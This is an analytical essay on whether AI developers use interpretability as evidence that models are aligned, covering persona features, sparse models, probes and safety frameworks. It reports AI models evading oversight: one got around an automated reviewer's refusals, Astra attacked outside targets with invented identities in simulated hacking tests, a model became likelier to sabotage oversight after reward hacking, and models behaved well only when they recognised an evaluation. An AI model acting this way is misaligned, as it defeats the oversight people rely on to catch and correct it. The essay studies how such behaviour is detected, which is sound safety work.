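The most useful result for a developer is that the toxic persona feature can become more active before misalignment appears in behavioural tests. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. Misalignment appeared in their behavioural tests when 25% of the health advice was bad, or 75% of the code, but the feature was already more active at 5%, when the behavioural score was still zero. It was also more active in a model that they had trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on their main misalignment test, although other tests found that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

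Developers lack this kind of evidence when a model misbehaves too rarely for testers to notice. The warning might be too sensitive, though. For code, the feature was raised when the proportion of bad data was one-fifteenth of the level at which the model visibly misbehaved, so a developer who rejected every model with a raised feature would reject many that behaved well.

The feature also separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones, but the researchers had selected it by comparing many of the same models, so the results for mixed data and for cheating are better evidence.

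Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They knew what the misbehaviour was, had prompts that reliably produced it, and could detect it with an automated grader. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so the change they were looking for was probably one of the largest inside the model. A frontier model goes through much longer and more varied training, and its developer may not know what to look for.

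The researchers also tried the first step without the 44 prompts, ranking the features by their activity on the fine-tuning data alone. The top 100, few enough for people to examine one by one, still included the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features. But the researchers still needed examples of bad behaviour to show that a feature causes it, so their "early warning system" for unexpected misalignment is a proposal.

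Chains of thought also provided clues, as some of the misaligned versions of o3-mini referred in theirs to a "bad boy persona". Correcting the misalignment didn't require interpretability either, since further training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the persona representation before training any misaligned model. If that result holds up, a developer could have a detector ready before fine-tuning begins, which would remove one objection to the 2025 method. The detector would still catch only this kind of misalignment.

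### Models built to be readable

In an ordinary model, a single neuron takes part in many unrelated computations, so examining it on its own reveals little. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code in a way meant to make them easier to inspect. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

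The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well, and called what was left a circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance. When they removed only the circuit, the model did badly at the task.

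One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using 12 components and 9 connections. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. The first indicates whether the token is a quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer finds the opening mark and copies the second number to the end of the text, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark.

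A circuit for closing lists is more interesting for safety. The model determines whether a list is inside another list by detecting open brackets and averaging the signal over all the text so far. If there are k open brackets in n tokens, the average is roughly proportional to k/n. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that a long enough list would dilute the average until the model failed to register the outer bracket. In tests, the model failed as predicted, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An equally good explanation of when a model deceives people would be very valuable.

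Understanding how a model handles brackets is still very far from understanding deception, however. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues conclude that it will be infeasible to fully interpret frontier models with their method, or to train frontier models that are interpretable from the start. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They also concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

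The researchers suggest building a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3 and looking for patterns that also occur in larger models. They also suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. In a small trial, they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated the change across, and the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second trial on a different task had a weaker effect.

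Gao and colleagues think a developer could train such a sparse counterpart on only a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception or goal-seeking, and that this might be useful in a safety case. This is the most direct link OpenAI's researchers have drawn between interpretability and the kind of argument needed for a release decision. But the sparse counterpart, like a probe, would need realistic examples of deception to learn from.

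Later work supports the basic result. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested one of OpenAI's sparse models and found that a substantial fraction of its remaining weights could be explained one at a time, which was not true of an ordinary comparison model.

### What OpenAI relied on to release Astra

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model's own alignment the main protection against misaligned behaviour and writes, "There is no substitute for this." OpenAI's evidence that Astra is aligned comes from how the model behaves. The sections on alignment and monitorability report no results from studying Astra's features, circuits or other internals.

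Some of the behavioural evidence is good. OpenAI built two of the tests after Astra had finished training, so the model couldn't have learned to pass them. In one, an automated reviewer had just refused permission for an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In the other, the model encountered a barrier such as an access error. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

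The outside testers had more trouble interpreting their results. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning effort. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned.

AISI, by contrast, did find misbehaviour. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code into open-source software. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. But Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. AISI could not yet tell whether Astra attacks only targets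 that it correctly believes are fake, which would be much less alarming.

OpenAI has its own check for whether a model behaves well because it is thinking about oversight. A monitor reads Astra's chain of thought and makes this judgement, which OpenAI acknowledges is "necessarily not causal". A model may mention a grader without being influenced by it, or be influenced without mentioning it.

Interpretability would have been most useful here because steering can test causes, as OpenAI's researchers showed with the toxic persona feature. OpenAI could have applied to Astra the kind of steering that Hua and colleagues used against evaluation awareness, then checked whether the model still respected the refusals. Even if the experiment had failed, readers would have learned something about how far the methods can be trusted on a frontier model.

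OpenAI may have used something close to interpretability in its biology assessment of Astra. The model refuses many dangerous questions, so its raw scores understate what it knows. OpenAI used "probes" to identify refusals and counted every refusal as a correct answer. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90.00%, above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. The test was one of three, out of four, that led OpenAI to treat the model as High in biology. The probes detected refusals, not bad intentions, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they read activations.

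OpenAI now also has alignment evaluations that can block a model's internal use. These resemble required evidence, the strongest of the five jobs, but OpenAI doesn't say that any of them involves interpretability.

OpenAI says its published account of Astra's safeguards summarizes an internal report containing details it considers unsuitable for disclosure. OpenAI may have reassuring interpretability results that it didn't publish, but its stated case for release, that Astra respects restrictions better than Sol, doesn't depend on them.

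OpenAI has done interpretability research but, at least for Astra, hasn't used it as published evidence of alignment, most likely because the methods aren't ready. The toxic persona feature was found in GPT-4o, and OpenAI would have to train a new autoencoder on Astra before looking for anything similar. It would then be searching for a problem it couldn't describe in advance, and Wang and colleagues did not show that this is possible.

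OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of Astra's safety published on the day of release, says that Astra's reduced monitorability shows "the importance of developing alignment auditing techniques beyond examining the model's chain of thought". The sentence doesn't mention interpretability. That week, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, gave interpretability as an example of the new techniques auditors need, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

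### Meta and xAI

The table separates what each company studies from what it offers as evidence when it releases a model. The OpenAI entries come from the two 2025 papers and the main part of Astra's system card. They don't cover OpenAI's other system cards or any interpretability research it published in 2026. "Not searched" marks an open question, and such research may well exist.

| Company | Interpretability research | Evidence of alignment at release | Which case holds |
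|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Persona features; weight-sparse models | Astra: behavioural tests and written reasoning | Research done, not used |
| Meta | Not searched | Muse Spark: behavioural tests and written reasoning | Undetermined |
| xAI | Not searched, including job advertisements | Grok models: tests of honesty and sycophancy | Undetermined |

Meta's use of interpretability is clearer in its releases than in its research. Meta promises in its framework that its preparedness reports will contain enough evidence to justify the rating of the risk that remains after safeguards. Any interpretability result that was important to that rating should therefore appear in the report, unless Meta redacted it as a trade secret. The Muse Spark report relied instead on the model's behaviour and written reasoning. Meta's closest equivalent to OpenAI's statement on auditing was its remark in that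 report that methods for understanding models' objectives are becoming more important.

The framework also commits Meta to publishing a model spec, which describes how its models should behave, and to reporting how well each model follows it. The spec will cover values and objectives, including whether a model accepts being shut down. Meta says it will evaluate the model's "behavior" against the spec, so even its evidence about a model's objectives will come from observing the model rather than examining its internals.

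None of this shows what Meta's researchers study. Its Fundamental AI Research laboratory has published work for over a decade, and an interpretability paper from there would have no particular reason to appear in a preparedness report. Other people also do interpretability research on Meta's openly released models. Ren and colleagues, for example, tried honesty steering on Llama 2. That work adds to what is known about Meta's models, but it isn't evidence that Meta relies on interpretability.

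xAI's release documents offer less to go on. Its recent model cards report scores for honesty and sycophancy, which come from the model's answers. The circuit breakers in its draft framework show that the company knew of methods that work on activations, but not whether it ever used them.

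## What the differences show about confidence in interpretability

OpenAI studies interpretability but didn't use it as published evidence that Astra was aligned, and Meta and xAI defend their releases with what their models write and do. Most developers leave interpretability out of their frameworks or make it optional. In one sense, they probably don't trust it yet, which would explain these choices. But the frameworks are weak evidence of that distrust, even though developers might be expected to include the methods they trust.

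The claim about what developers leave out is well supported. OpenAI makes interpretability an optional safeguard, Meta promises only to disclose training that reduces it, and xAI doesn't mention it. None of the passages that METR quotes from Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver mentions examining a model's activations or weights. As far as these documents show, none of the companies would hold back a model because it lacked an interpretability result.

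The claim that developers write the methods they trust into their frameworks is much weaker, because they also leave out methods they use. Since August 2026 OpenAI has required activation classifiers on its most capable training runs, but its framework doesn't include them. In 2022 Anthropic described its open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for harms that nobody has listed in advance. Yet Stelling and colleagues gave no company, including Anthropic, more than 10% for committing to look for new kinds of risk this way. Conversely, xAI wrote the MASK honesty test into its framework as a condition of deployment, then played down the result when Grok Code Fast 1 failed it.

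An omission is informative only if a company that trusted the method would probably have included it. Suppose 70% of companies that trusted interpretability would still leave it out, because of lawyers, templates or habit, compared with 95% of companies that distrusted it. Omitting it would then raise the probability that a company distrusts interpretability from 50% to only about 58% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70)). The 70% is invented, and whether it is realistic depends on how good the other explanations for the omission are.

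### Other reasons to leave interpretability out

Five explanations don't require a developer to distrust interpretability. Each makes a prediction that the three companies' documents can test, at least roughly.

| Explanation | Prediction | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal exposure | Vague wording, above all in documents with legal force | Partial fit | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| Shared templates | The same gaps as the template | Poor fit | Partial fit | Good fit |
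| Little in-house research | No mention where there is no research team | Fails | Unclear | Unclear |
| Models not yet dangerous enough | Requirements appear once models cross thresholds | Fit until August 2026 | Good fit | Partial fit |
| Preference for behavioural evidence | No role for a model's internals even when methods work | Poor fit | Partial fit | Possible |

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. For the smallest company the law fully covers, with about $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation would be 0.2% of that revenue. Lawsuits and embarrassment are probably stronger reasons for caution than the fines. Lawyers would have an obvious reason to cut a promise to verify alignment with immature tools.

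OpenAI's documents partly fit this explanation, since interpretability is missing from the framework it designated under SB 53 and remains in the one it treats as its own policy. But OpenAI made interpretability optional in April 2025 and xAI dropped circuit breakers that August, both before SB 53 became law. Meta added its duty to disclose in April 2026, after the law took effect. A company mainly worried about liability would be unlikely to have volunteered that duty, even with its exposure limited to "known issues".

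METR had described the common elements of safety frameworks by August 2024, when few companies had a framework. All twelve frameworks that METR later compared include deployment safeguards, accountability and a process for updates. METR's nine elements do not include evidence that a model is aligned, so a company that used such a list as a template could leave out interpretability without having considered it.

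Copying explains the most at xAI, which took much of its 2026 text from the EU Code, where interpretability has almost no role. Copying explains less at Meta, which wrote its own definition of loss of control as the failure of particular safety controls, and very little at OpenAI, which wrote one of the earliest frameworks.

OpenAI has an interpretability team and still made the method optional, so a lack of in-house research can't explain every case. It's unclear whether it explains Meta's and xAI's choices. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named Google DeepMind and OpenAI as other companies with "some interpretability efforts". He didn't name Meta or xAI, but he was giving examples, so the omission is only weak evidence that they lacked such efforts.

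In-house research might make a company less willing to promise results. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI know from their own experiments how long it takes to explain a single circuit in a small model. A company with no such team might promise more because it doesn't know how long the work takes.

One view is that developers will require better evidence of alignment once their models are capable enough to be dangerous. The frameworks encourage this delay. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that companies currently use capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Evidence about a model's aims becomes necessary only after the model crosses one. Meta has rated its models moderate or lower for loss of control, so it hasn't yet had to decide what evidence of alignment it would accept.

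OpenAI lost this excuse in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It classed the model as Critical the next month. It made activation classifiers compulsory, as the explanation predicts, but still didn't ask for an interpretability result showing that Astra was aligned. xAI still calls loss-of-control scenarios speculative, which is consistent with its silence on interpretability, though it also concedes that frontier models can now help with cyberattacks.

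Some people doubt that evidence from inside a model could persuade anyone, even if it were correct. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, an essay by Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, was "somewhat skeptical" that anyone could convince others they had found a deceptive AI by non-behavioural methods. The worry is practical, because a board deciding whether to delay a profitable model would find it easier to act on a record of the model sabotaging its monitors than on rising activity in a feature that researchers had labelled "deception".

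However, the three companies don't seem to hold this as a principle. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought, and Meta says behavioural assessments have inherent limits. Amodei makes the opposing case, writing that interacting with a model to find out whether it is deceptive is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may teach you something but is obviously unreliable.

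Together these explanations account fairly well for xAI's silence on interpretability, and for much of Meta's. They are weakest for OpenAI, which has the researchers, wrote its own framework, has classed a model as Critical, and already reads activations at scale. The best remaining explanation for OpenAI is doubt about whether interpretability can show that a model is aligned. A weak role for interpretability is therefore more convincing evidence of distrust at OpenAI than at Meta or xAI, even though OpenAI gives it the largest role of the three.

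### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Amodei expected tests based on interpretability to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models, such as those at AI Safety Level 4 in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues found that version 2.2 of that policy, from May 2025, expressed an intent to develop assurance processes without details of how Anthropic would do so. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, so this comparison holds only for 2025, but it shows that a company can be very hopeful about a method without committing to use it.

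Unlike most developers, Google DeepMind gives misalignment its own capability levels. But in version 3.0 of its framework it calls these levels "exploratory and intended for illustration only", so it doesn't say how much misalignment risk it would accept. For models at the higher level of instrumental reasoning, it says it is "actively researching" what to do.

Both companies have well-known interpretability teams. If confidence led directly to requirements, these are the frameworks where one would expect to find them.

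### Amodei's bet

Statements by people in the field are better evidence of confidence in interpretability than omissions from company policies. Amodei's essay is among the most optimistic statements by the head of a leading developer. He wants a "brain scan" for AI that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power, and he would "bet strongly" that interpretability will reach this point within five to ten years. Anthropic wants interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" sooner, by 2027.

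The essay's dates are less reassuring than its tone. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, but he bets that interpretability will be able to provide the scan he describes sometime between 2030 and 2035. On these dates, the scan would arrive years after the models it is meant to check unless Anthropic meets its more ambitious goal, which is why he calls the situation a race.

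He also acknowledged how much remained to be done. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the researchers had found about 3% at most. As evidence that the tools were already useful, he cited an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and some of them used interpretability productively. This shows that the tools can help, but not that the teams needed them to succeed.

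Amodei nevertheless opposed laws that would require such tests, because it wasn't clear what a law should ask companies to do. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release. That is close to the middle of the five-job scale, even though Amodei had more faith in the field than most. His reasoning applies equally to a company writing its own rules.

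### What Google DeepMind learned from sparse autoencoders

A month before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, the tool that OpenAI's researchers used to find the toxic persona. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders were better than simpler tools at a useful task, detecting harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model.

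The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 examples, including harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 examples with different jailbreaks and tricks. They compared an ordinary linear probe, which uses all the activations, with probes limited to a few of the autoencoder's features. They had expected a probe built on a few meaningful features to handle unfamiliar jailbreaks better, because it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

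The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data, and one that used about 20 fitted it but did distinctly worse on the new examples. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information the probe needed.

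The autoencoder did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting details, such as ending in brackets. The researchers then removed these differences. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with simple methods on tasks of this kind.

Smith and colleagues decided to put less effort into research on sparse autoencoders, while keeping them as a tool. They said that one task didn't justify the change alone, and that other teams' negative results also influenced them. In their experiment, sparse autoencoders did poorly and probes did very well. This raised confidence in interpretability as a low-compute way to detect misuse, but lowered confidence in it as a route to a full account of what a model is thinking. Asking only whether developers trust interpretability would miss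 this difference.

### Why Nanda doesn't expect reliable detection

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda, one of the researchers on that project, replied to the hopes Amodei had raised. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He still agrees that a deceptive model can easily say whatever its testers want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing, which is why people find that path appealing. But he objects that people apply a strict standard to behavioural tests and a lenient one to interpretability.

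His doubts come down to a few problems. Current tools miss some features and misdescribe others, and nobody has a list of a model's true features to check them against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases as well as cleaner structure. The worst problem for a safety case is that it is very hard to prove that a model lacks something. Although finding a mechanism for deception would be important, researchers who find none may have missed it.

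*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and they recovered only 9% of those features. The rate for real models may be higher or lower. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a feature for deceiving overseers, and its autoencoder would find such a feature 9% of the time. A search that finds nothing should lower the developer's estimate only to about 48% (0.455 / 0.955). This criticism applies less to OpenAI's toxic persona result, because the researchers confirmed by steering that the feature they had found affected the model's behaviour.

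Nanda still wants researchers to pursue interpretability, as one layer of defence among several. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough definition of high reliability. Three monitors that each miss 10% of attacks could achieve this if they failed independently, since only 0.1% of attacks (0.1³) would get past all three. If they all missed the same attacks, three would be no better than one. A mediocre probe could therefore be worth adding to a good chain-of-thought monitor, as long as it makes different mistakes.

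He also hedges his forecast, calling it a very strong claim about future research and saying he can't predict what large numbers of automated AI researchers might achieve. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he described himself as "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective.

### The pragmatic turn and its critics

At the end of November 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team was disappointed by its own and others' progress toward that goal. It would now choose problems that matter for safety, measure success on concrete tasks, and try the simplest methods first.

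Its main example came from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

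This is the best evidence that interpretability can already matter when assessing a frontier model, because behavioural tests alone had given a falsely perfect score. The size of the problem is still uncertain. Google DeepMind says the steering only partially removed the model's awareness, so the true rate could be higher, but it also warns that side effects of steering are hard to rule out, so the rate could be lower. The method was useful even though the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

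Leo Gao of OpenAI, first author of the work on sparse models, defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks reports of its death "have been greatly exaggerated" and points to circuits, including those in his own research, that are becoming simpler and more faithful to what the model does. He wants full understanding partly because it makes it much easier to work out what is going on in a model.

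The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Google DeepMind can't rule out that the ambitious approach would succeed with more time, and Gao and colleagues had already conceded that they couldn't fully interpret a frontier model with their method. They disagree mainly about whether understanding is worth pursuing before it helps with a task. *A Pragmatic Vision* favours work that is useful within about ten years, and especially within two to five.

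*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that judging interpretability by task performance will crowd out research aimed at understanding models, because interpretability takes extra effort and must compete with methods that don't look inside the model. This is a fair warning about research, but judging by task performance is more promising for safety frameworks. A company could require a probe to catch a stated share of planted deception, but it can't easily set a threshold for "understanding".

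OpenAI, too, has been cautious about what its research can do. Its *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* is upbeat about the day-to-day value of sparse models, reporting that bigger and sparser models can be more capable while their circuits become simpler. But in remarks quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI experiment finds that sparse models could give AI builders the tools*, OpenAI also called the field "a very ambitious bet" and said that the path from low-level details to explanations of complex behaviour is much longer and more difficult. Given this caution, OpenAI is unlikely to make a release depend on its interpretability research.

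The interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* expresses confidence that researchers can build the necessary tools, but leaves open whether they will do so before developers widely deploy superintelligent models. Goodfire sells interpretability, so its optimism is weaker evidence than an admission of doubt would be. It has agreed to analyse OpenAI's models during training, which is mild evidence that OpenAI expects to learn something, though a company may well fund research because it is unsure of the answer.

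In 2026, confidence in interpretability seems to have risen for some methods and fallen for others. Results for sparse autoencoders got worse, while OpenAI made activation classifiers compulsory. OpenAI's difficulty in reading Astra's reasoning also gave it a new reason to want evidence from inside the model, but this doesn't show that interpretability methods are reliable.

### Whether naming a method shows more confidence than silence

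OpenAI names steering and interpretability as possible safeguards against deception but suggests only behavioural tests of whether they work. Naming them probably shows slightly more confidence than leaving them out would. OpenAI's list of Value Alignment safeguards has only two entries, so it must have thought the idea at least plausible. It later adopted a related tool for monitoring.

The difference is small, because OpenAI's entry comes with no test that OpenAI could fail. xAI's first draft is a useful warning, because anyone who took its mention of circuit breakers as a sign of confidence would have been wrong within six months.

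Meta's promise to disclose training that reduces interpretability ranks lower on the scale than OpenAI's entry but may reveal as much. Meta gives such training as an example of something that could stop safety results from carrying over to the real world, which makes sense only if Meta thinks that being able to interpret a model contributes to safety. Meta probably meant legible reasoning, in which case its confidence is in the chain of thought and not in the study of activations.

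The documents therefore show only that none of these three developers has committed itself to needing an interpretability result. They don't show how confident the developers are in interpretability. Inferring low confidence would be a guess, and it would combine doubts about proving a model aligned, which almost everyone shares, with doubts about catching a harmful request, a task that a simple probe can do very well.

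A developer could show its confidence in interpretability by accepting a test that it might fail. For example, it could train some models to deceive, have a separate team try to find them with probes, publish how many the team caught, and hold back its next release if that number fell below a limit set in advance. How much the result meant would depend on how closely the planted deception resembled real deception, but the test would at least produce a detection rate. OpenAI, the only one of the three known to require a tool that reads activations, gave no detection rate for its classifiers when it announced them.
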